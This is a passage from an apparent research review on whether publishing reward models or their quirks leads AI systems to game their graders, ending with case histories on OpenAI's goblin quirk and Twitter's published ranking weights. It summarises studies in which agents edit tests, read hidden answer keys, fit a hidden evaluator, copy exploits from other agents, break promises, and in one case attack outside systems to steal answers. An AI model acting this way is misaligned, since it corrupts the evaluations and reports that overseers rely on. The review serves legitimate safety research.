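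Zhong and colleagues then changed the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from cheating by editing them. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still cheat with code that recognised the test's input or with the always-equal objects.

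Read-only access is the closest of these conditions to publication. Someone who downloads a reward model can study it at length, but changing the download doesn't change the copy the developer uses. Because editable tests let a model change its grader and publication doesn't, the high default rates are a poor guide to what publishing would cause.

Hiding tests hurts honest work because tests contain information about the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared runs of two 2026 models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, with the tests from earlier requests either visible or hidden. The visible tests helped agents avoid breaking earlier work and revealed names and conventions that later tests assumed. The comparison did not measure cheating.

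Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, varied whether models were shown the tests and what instructions they were given on 148 hard programming tasks. Five small models passed 15.5% to 24.4% of the tasks on the first try without seeing the tests, and 37.2% to 54.7% when shown them, including in runs where the prompt forbade using them. Since the same tests decided the score, these gains could come from a better grasp of the task or from code tailored to the tests.

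### Whether hiding stops the attempt

The design of ImpossibleBench almost guarantees the near-zero cheating rate under hidden tests. An agent that can't see the altered test has no reason to return 3 when the right answer is 2, however willing it is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues count only successful cheats, and found that most of the few passes under hidden tests came from code written to accept a wide range of inputs. The experiment therefore shows that hiding tests stops cheats from succeeding, but not that it makes a model less inclined to try.

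Detecting attempts to game a grader requires a record of what the agent did. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) logged every command and file that 13 models used on multi-step tasks. In one task, o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It listed the folder, noticed a file of answers that belonged to the grader and copied them. When Thaman removed that file, o3 did the work honestly. Closing off such openings across the benchmark cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The changes went beyond hiding files, so reduced visibility may not explain the whole drop. Hiding files probably hurt task performance less here than in ImpossibleBench because the files that Thaman removed were of no use to an honest agent.

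Other agents look for a grader that they can't see. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that asks agents to draw a picture for a competition. The scoring rubric is meant to stay secret, but a configuration file reveals where it is. Opening the rubric counts as cheating whether or not it helps. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never opened it, GPT-6 Sol did in 40% of runs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 90%, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash every time. GPT-6 Astra did, however, cheat in 90% of runs in the mathematics category. Phan and colleagues did not run the drawing task without the clue or with the rubric in plain view, so the results show that some agents cheat when a rubric is only nominally secret, but not whether they would cheat more if it were open.

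An agent may try to game its grader even without a real target. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, saw o3 write code to read an answer key that did not exist.

Hiding a grader's code also does little to prevent gaming if the agent can still request scores. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which GLM-5.2 trained legitimate classifiers, then wrote a script to choose a cutoff for each dataset. The script sent different cutoffs to the hidden evaluation service and kept whichever scored best. It made 128 such calls, so much of the model's reported margin over earlier methods came from fitting the grader.

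In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a model it had deliberately trained in hackable environments looked aligned in tests with no evident grader, but in simulations it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. Testing a model without a visible grader can therefore make it look safer than it is.

### How much comes from seeing the scoring code

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, offers a more natural comparison. o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's two main sets of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on the other, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR suggested that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to think about doing so.

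METR also gave two alternative explanations, that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and that the two sets of tasks used different scaffolding, the software through which a model acts on a computer. Later evidence on difficulty is mixed. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

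The scaffolding explanation has stronger support. When Phan and colleagues replaced Muse Spark 1.3's own software with a general-purpose alternative, its rate of opening the secret rubric rose from 0% to 100%. The change was smaller for other models.

METR also searched the two sets differently. On RE-Bench, staff read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found hacking. On HCAST, they relied on another language model to flag suspicious runs, and METR warned that this method might have missed some. The 43-fold gap is too large to attribute to the search alone, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of visible scoring code.

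Some models barely respond to such information. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with flawed graders, each with a hint from which a model could work out the flaw. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to exploit the flaws during reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for them. EleutherAI then trained models directly on examples of exploits and tested them on types of flaw that the training had not covered. When the prompt asked for exploits, a Qwen model and one of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models each found about 35%. When it did not, the GPT-OSS model still exploited about 25% and the Qwen model less than 5%, so the two had similar ability to exploit flaws but very different tendencies to do so.

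### Instructions and a way out

Changing the prompt sometimes reduced cheating as much as hiding the tests did, even though the models could still see them. Zhong and colleagues first told agents to follow the written task and pass all the tests on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time. When a stricter prompt told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. Neither model did noticeably worse on the unaltered problems with the stricter prompt.

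On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. GPT-5 could still cheat just as easily, so much of its earlier cheating may have come from having no honest way to finish. Phan and colleagues make the related criticism that obviously impossible tasks can lead agents to treat the assignment as broken and try to repair it.

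Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, had agents build machine-learning systems while a simulated user kept asking for a higher score on examples whose answers were in the folder. In a pilot, every run reached 100% on those examples, while accuracy on hidden ones stayed near 81%. In the main study, 403 of 1,326 runs exploited the visible answers. In a follow-up test, an explicit ban cut exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. In METR's tests, telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one RE-Bench task, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs.

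### Exploits that spread between agents

A model can also learn about a grader's weakness from an exploit that another agent has found. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* with two small open models they had trained to cheat. One added a configuration file that made failing tests show up as passes, and the other ended the test program early with a signal of success. The researchers gave fourteen other models up to ten of these agents' submissions, all from other tasks, as reference material. They counted a submission as a hack only if its code contained a known trick, passed the flawed grader and failed a second, stricter one.

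The table gives the percentage of submissions that contained a confirmed hack after a model had seen ten examples.

| Model that saw the examples | Altered test report | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
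| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that the configuration trick spread more because a configuration file looks like a normal part of the test setup, while an early exit looks unrelated to the task. GPT-5.5 resisted at first, but when its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it used the configuration trick in up to 25% of those cases.

They also derived when a rare hack spreads through a chain of agents, each of which sees k passing submissions from the one before. The share of hacks grows if

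R = kθ / u

is greater than 1, where θ is the chance that an agent adopts the hack after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u is its success rate without any. With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, R is 1.25 and the hack spreads. If the agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, R falls to 0.625 and the hack dies out, because honest solutions crowd it out. A published exploit is therefore most likely to catch on where honest success is rare.

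Some models can pick up a trick from a description in words. When one of the cheating models wrote plans instead of code, Llama 3.3 followed the configuration trick in 16% to 41% of problems, though it had copied the same trick from code in no more than 1.3% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the trick from the plans in only 6% to 10% of problems.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used the ImpossibleBench problems to separate the availability of an exploit from its approval. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, and all could run the faulty tests. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone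 cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given that sentence, while team agents without the sentence or any earlier work to read cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence added information about what the grader would accept, but no new access to the grader.

When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the commercial models and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

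One of Vaid's conditions is closer to finding an exploit on the internet, because agents working alone saw a working cheat with no author or label. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, a much smaller effect than approval had in teams. When Vaid added a note to an accepted cheat saying that the test was known to be faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in the model used in most of the experiments. Labelling a flaw as a flaw may therefore discourage some models from exploiting it, which is a small point in favour of publishing lists of quirks.

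### From a visible grader to a published one

An agent can exploit a grader inside its task more easily than one on the internet, because it doesn't have to know beforehand that the grader exists, search for it or remember it. A test file also contains the answers to the problem at hand, while a reward model's weights only provide a way to score answers. The cheating rates in ImpossibleBench and the public-score study therefore probably overstate how often an ordinary model would exploit a published reward model.

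Publishing only the names of the scoring criteria reveals even less. *GRACE-DS* (2026) instructed data-science agents to maximise their reward and gave some of them the names of the public criteria. It found no failure serious enough to rule out deployment, but quality on hidden tests could fall while the reward stayed near its usual level, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

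Vaid's result with the sentence about acceptance is the most relevant to publishing descriptions, because the sentence changed behaviour through information alone. But the sentence was part of the agent's instructions, which influence a model far more than a page in its training data. The result doesn't show whether a belief acquired in training would have a similar effect.

A developer can release a reward model to researchers and still keep it out of the folders where its own agents work. But an agent with internet access and enough computing power could download the reward model and score its drafts without limit, much as GLM-5.2 did with 128 calls to a hosted service. The developer can block the download in its own training runs and tests, but not for agents that other people run.

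## Experiments in which models learn from text what is rewarded

A published list of a reward model's quirks can end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then act on beliefs about a grader that their task never mentions. The list leads to gaming only if a model retains its claims, recalls them during a relevant task and acts on them, and if the habit survives the rest of training.

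Researchers test these steps with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on text made for the experiment. They choose a claim, usually a false one, and describe a world in which it is true. A language model splits the description into separate facts and writes thousands of documents about them, such as news articles, company memos and textbook chapters. The researchers then train the target model to predict each next token of these documents, just as it first learned from web text. Afterwards the model tends to answer questions and act as if the claim were true, and researchers mean only this when they say the model believes the claim. Web-style text seems well suited to teaching models facts. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that documents taught a model facts about Claude's constitution better than conversations with the same content.

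### Documents about a model that cheats

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it more likely to reward hack. (This is a different Anthropic team from the one that studied exploits spreading between agents.) They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as reward hacking whenever it can and the other describing it as never doing so. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

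The researchers trained models of several sizes on one set or the other, then gave them tasks on which they could cheat. One task was to write a persuasive phone review, and exaggerating the phone's features or playing down reported faults would be a hack. The table gives the percentage of responses that met the criteria for a hack, and the percentage in which the model's private notes showed it reasoning about how to maximise reward.

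| Model and measure | Before the documents | Documents in which Claude cheats | Documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, hacks | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku (a smaller Claude model), hacks | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

An honest answer could meet some of the criteria, so the differences between columns are more informative than any single figure. Some models didn't fit the pattern. One large model did not hack more after learning from the documents in which Claude cheats, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A small model, which often lost track of its task, did not hack less after learning from the opposite set of documents.

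The reassuring documents also made the largest model reason about reward more often. Hu and colleagues attribute this to some of the documents, which present following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. A publisher who writes that a grader is sound and rewards good work may likewise teach a model to think about the grader.

Serious cheating stayed rare. The researchers gave the Haiku models simple programming problems along with the grading code, which had comments pointing out a weakness. The model trained on documents in which Claude cheats tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. A model given no documents tried in 0.02% of cases, and none of the other models succeeded.

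Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through training closer to what Anthropic uses for its products. Every version of this training reduced test overwriting to zero or to within error of zero. All but one version also removed the rise in deception. In that one, deceptive reasoning went from 0.1% to 1.5%. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some were within the margin of error.

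A model can look normal after such training and still be affected by it. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on the documents and then on ordinary helpful conversations, after which all the models rarely reasoned about reward. They then ran reinforcement learning in a toy setting that rewarded cheating as well as honest work. Every model cheated more, but those trained on the documents in which Claude cheats reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

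The documents in which Claude cheats came to 150 million tokens, or roughly 110 million words, and those in which it doesn't came to 92 million tokens. Most of the change happened within the first 59 million tokens, but that is still far more text than anyone is likely to write about one grader. The documents also came all together, at the end of the models' initial training. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that they don't point to an immediate safety problem.

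These documents described how Claude behaves, so the models may have imitated a character. A list of a reward model's quirks describes no character, so it is useful only to a model that already seeks a high score.

### A list of quirks taught through documents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that Anthropic researchers built to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it does so. They challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The practice model that Sheshadri and colleagues released is a replica they built from Llama 3.3 70B with the same documents.

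The documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models and credited them to an Oxford study. In this fictional world, for example, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it is unsuitable, and penalise health answers that suggest seeing a doctor. The model was therefore in much the same position as one whose training data included a widely discussed audit of reward models.

Both teams also trained the model to use what it had learned. Sheshadri and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, some of them under an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. They counted the biases each answer exploited, then trained the model to prefer answers that exploited more. One of the 52 biases was that reward models penalise any admission that training has distorted a model's behaviour, and they used it in a later stage to teach concealment. They held back five of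 the other 51 by removing every example to which those five might apply, so the model could know about them only from the documents.

They then wrote 100 prompts for each of ten biases, the five they had held back and five of the 46 in the training examples. Training made the model exploit both groups more often. The researchers also found a feature inside the model that was active both when it exploited quite different biases and when it processed the documents. This suggests that the model had learned something like a general rule, to do whatever reward models favour, as well as separate habits.

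The result depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-back biases less often than before. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which the answer could have exploited a held-back bias but did not.

In another test, models read news articles, one of which revealed a new preference of reward models, and then answered a question about a different article. The researchers compared how often a model adopted the preference when it was attributed to reward models and when it was attributed to someone else, such as a mathematician. The gap between the two rates grew by 11 percentage points over training for the original model, a version of Haiku, but barely grew for the Llama version.

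If a model is already trying to please reward models, text alone can lead it to exploit a quirk it was never trained to exploit. The researchers gave the model this motive on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that optimises for its grader's approval and one that optimises for its users' interests behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by making the grader and the users disagree. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, collaborated on the work.

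Teaching a model only that the grader likes a certain coding style isn't enough to test whether the model tries to please the grader. If it adopts the style, it may have inferred that users like the style too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents saying that EU law required a coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style.

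Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite documents. They chose matters of style with no right answer, such as whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. For one copy, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

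where R is the share of answers that show the feature f (here, comprehensions), G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the rival authority prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. A rate that starts near 0 or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers mostly compare log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), instead of the rates themselves. In this example the log-odds gap is about 3.6.

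The rival authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it. The documents for each authority totalled about 10 million tokens. They described what the authority wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not put the claims in the prompt because models often disbelieved them there, or recognised a test and did what they thought the testers wanted.

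### Checking the measurement

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the authority each version was trained to please. For instance, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training did move it towards users.

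Højmark's team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to reward hack, using reinforcement learning on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the tests. For one of these models, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports that the gap rose from 33 to 86 points, while the paper also gives a rise from 29 to 83. Both sets of figures come from the same test of comprehensions against loops, but the larger figures average the grader's gaps against all three rivals, while the smaller ones cover only the contest between the grader and users.

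| Model | Gap averaged over three rivals | Gap against users only |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 33 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | 86 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | 15 | 7 |

Kimi, a Chinese open model, showed a smaller rise, which fits Redwood's impression that it took up hacking less readily. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps probably reflect a general tendency to please the grader.

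### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3. This part of the training aimed at raw ability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

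The grader's gap against each rival grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the shift was specific to the grader. The researchers concluded that the rise did not happen because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and small or uncertain on the other two, including the one closest to real programming work.

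A preference for one kind of Python loop is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

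| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The pattern also appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports. But before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Those documents therefore did little to make it less honest, while documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word almost every time. A true public statement that a grader rewards honesty might improve such a model's behaviour, but only while the model expects that grader to be scoring it, whereas a published quirk would make its behaviour worse.

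The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and OpenAI had not given these checkpoints the safety training that released models receive. The copies were also tested right after training on the documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether such beliefs would survive further training. The motive doesn't depend on documents. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues report that the Anthropic model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key only after reinforcement learning on 80 hackable environments.

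### Permission to hack

Whether the developer has permitted hacking also affects what a model generalises from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in coding environments with known flaws, and the models went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When a line in the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) call this inoculation prompting, and found in four other settings that asking for an unwanted behaviour during training reduced how much of it the model learned. The usual explanation is that a model with permission doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules.

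Adding a note to a list of quirks saying that exploiting them is harmless may not give a publisher the same protection. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a similar approach by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to approve of hacking, even under hostile questioning. After reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, however, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. Permission to hack in the training prompt did prevent the wider misbehaviour, although Jose and Stastny note that an outside replication with other models found no measurable benefit from it.

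Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour. To check, they wrote documents linking reward hacking to a trait that the model didn't already associate with it, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model's answers to ethical questions showed this preference much more often. Text can therefore link a new trait to a habit that the model acquires only later.

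### The argument for keeping descriptions private

These experiments support an argument for secrecy. Reinforcement learning can train a model to seek high scores from its grader, and the model can learn from text how to get them. A researcher who finds a quirk in a reward model should therefore report it privately to the developer, because a public description could end up in the training data of every later model.

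The danger is greatest for quirks that a policy wouldn't find on its own. In the earlier example, a policy that wrote an odd string in one answer in a million might never learn that the reward model favours it. If reading about the string raised that rate to one in a thousand, the string would appear about twice in each training step of 2,048 answers. With the same score bonus and penalty as before, training could then raise its share to about 5% of answers. Jose and Stastny's model similarly learned to hack sooner after reading the documents, and nearly every run was hacking within 10 to 15 steps. Secrecy would help much less with a familiar quirk such as length, because policies already write long answers and the web is full of text about this quirk.

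The argument is also weaker when the text describes someone else's grader. If a policy pads its answers because of what it learned from text about one company's reward model, but its own grader penalises padding, it will lose points and training will discourage the habit. After training ends, no such penalty would correct a mistake of this kind.

Developers could respond by removing such text from their training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without most discussion of AI. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the initial training data. They described situations to the models and asked them to choose between a good and a harmful action. The filtered model chose the harmful one 31% of the time, against 45% for the unfiltered model, and its average on standard ability tests was only a point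 lower. These simple two-option questions didn't involve gaming a grader. A company that wanted to hide its own reward model's quirks could filter more narrowly, by searching for the model's name and the text of any audits. But it can't filter other companies' data, and filtering doesn't stop an agent from looking up the audit on the web.

Another reply is that the effect of text is small after normal training. Højmark and colleagues wrote 10 million tokens for each authority, about as much text as a thousand long papers. That would be 0.002% of a 500-billion-token corpus like the one Tice and colleagues used. Højmark and colleagues trained on the documents undiluted, and even then their copies did not reliably recall the claims on some tasks.

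The effects of training on larger amounts of text can also fade. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories about AI systems. The systems behaved well in one version's stories and badly in the other's. After reinforcement learning had taught the models to reason, the two versions scored about the same on average in realistic agent tests, which included impossible coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Neither version differed significantly from a model trained without the stories. However, the stories weren't about what graders reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of publishing a reward model's quirk.

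Other effects of training on text have lasted. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. One model's rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments such gains persisted through reinforcement learning. If good behavior learned from text can survive later training, developers can't assume that later training will remove bad behavior learned the same way.

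Another argument for publishing is that public knowledge is worth the risk. Kutasov and colleagues' results show that text about AI can improve models as well as corrupt them, and so does the fall in hacking after Hu and colleagues trained models on reassuring documents. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the training text, cut harmful choices from 45% to 9% and worked better than filtering. Researchers also need shared examples to practise on. Hu and colleagues released both their sets of documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues released theirs about the 52 biases, although these releases add to the public text about reward hacking.

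Private reporting also works only when the person who finds a quirk knows whom to tell. If a company uses its reward model only internally, one message to the company reaches everyone who can fix the quirk. Once the weights are public, nobody has a list of the developers training against them, and a public notice may be the only warning those developers get.

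## What happened to scoring rules in use, public and secret

An experiment can vary the information a model has about its grader and hold everything else fixed, but the evidence on scoring rules in daily use comes from case histories, because no company is known to have run the same rule in public and in secret side by side. Companies also revise their rules while people adapt to them, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The record probably overstates how much more often people game published rules, because outsiders recognise gaming more easily when they know the rule. For example, a post that begs for replies is obviously a tactic if replies are known to raise a post's rank, but it just looks chatty if the rule is secret.

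### A secret reward that favoured goblins

One of the best-documented quirks in a commercial model came from a reward that nobody outside the company could see. ChatGPT users could once choose a personality called Nerdy, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI reports that a reward meant to encourage that style also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

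After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, some users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger. A second analysis found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as everything else. The staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs the policy had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward tended to score the versions with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

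OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the model write about creatures more often, and the company then used some of the model's outputs as examples to imitate in later training. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

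OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid the subject. Outsiders found the instruction before they had an explanation. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave its account after Wired reported on the instruction.

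That account is the only one, and no outsider has checked it. The comparison of paired outputs is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. The explanation for the spread is less certain, because OpenAI doesn't describe training a model without the reward, or without the reused examples, to see whether the habit disappeared.

Still, the case shows that a policy can exploit a quirk that the developer doesn't know about and outsiders can't study. Publication would probably have shortened the search. By November some people outside OpenAI suspected that something was wrong, and anyone with query access to the reward could have compared scores for the same answer with and without a goblin. Auditors would have been much less likely to find the quirk before the launch, because they would have had to think of testing for goblins. Publication would also have carried little risk here, since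 nobody gains by adding goblins to their text.

The quirk was easier to notice because it made an odd word appear in the text. A secret reward that favoured slightly overconfident answers would leave no sign as easy to count, and it is unknown how many such rewards are in use.

### Twitter's published weights

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code that chooses posts for its "For You" feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each user and post, machine-learned models estimate the probability P of each possible reaction, such as a like or a reply. The system multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds up the results:

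score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

Twitter published the weights in a file separate from the main code. According to Narayanan, no major platform had published its weights before. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a like counted as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as much as 75.

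Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. Counting a retweet as 1, the post scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.054, or 0.089. If the author adds a provocative question that doubles the chance of a reply to 0.4%, the score rises by 0.054. To gain as much from likes, the author would have to raise the chance of a like from 5% to almost 16%. Anyone who read the weights could see that starting arguments and answering the people who joined in would raise a post's score.

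They could not, however, score a draft, because Twitter withheld the models that estimate the probabilities, and the data behind them, to protect users' privacy. It also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared that people would use the code to game the system. This is like publishing a description of a reward model with its exact coefficients, but not its neural-network weights or query access to it.

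Narayanan thought it too early to tell whether the release would make gaming easier. He argued that the risk did not in principle justify secrecy, because a platform can detect gaming and adjust its rules. But he added that Twitter had just let go of many engineers who could have done that.

X then changed its mind about the weights more than once. It had promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that it never did, although Narayanan had noticed one early revision to the weights. In January 2026 X released code for a new system, built around its AI model Grok, and left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. The weights were still missing in May, when the newsletter helloai reviewed another release in *X just open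 sourced its algorithm*. That code revealed a defence against gaming. Video views add to a post's score only if the clip exceeds a minimum length, so adding a two-second clip to a text post doesn't help. Knowing this rule doesn't defeat it, since the author still has to make a longer video.

In August 2026 X published the weights again, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than the one before. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that outside researchers reviewed the code first. As in 2023, X chose to publish how it ranks acceptable posts but not how it catches unacceptable ones. This time it withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not use them to avoid detection.

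Anyone still following the 2023 weights in 2025 was relying on a rule that might no longer apply, which is how a price of opacity could arise in practice. These reversals would make a useful natural experiment if someone had counted reply-baiting or spam before and after each one, but nobody seems to have done so.

The closest thing to documented gaming is NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. It describes groups of accounts that jointly block, mute, unfollow and report a target to lower its reputation score. Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE* compares the result to a shadow ban imposed by bots. Twitter disputes that this is a vulnerability.

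According to the entry, attackers used the method in March and April 2023. The code came out on the last day of March, so at least some of them had probably worked out the method without it, since it's not hard to guess that mass reporting hurts an account. One benefit of publication was that outsiders could point to the mechanism in the code and register it as a flaw. The entry doesn't count the victims or compare the months before and after the release, so we can't tell from it whether the attacks became more common.

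Coordinated campaigns have targeted a different part of the platform, the list of trending topics. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023), Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues used data on such campaigns in India and Turkey to estimate how many extra tweets a hashtag received because it appeared on the list. They found a modest increase. Organisers were manipulating the list before Twitter released its feed code, but they gained limited extra attention. The study does not show what effect publishing the weights had.

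### PageRank and the market for links

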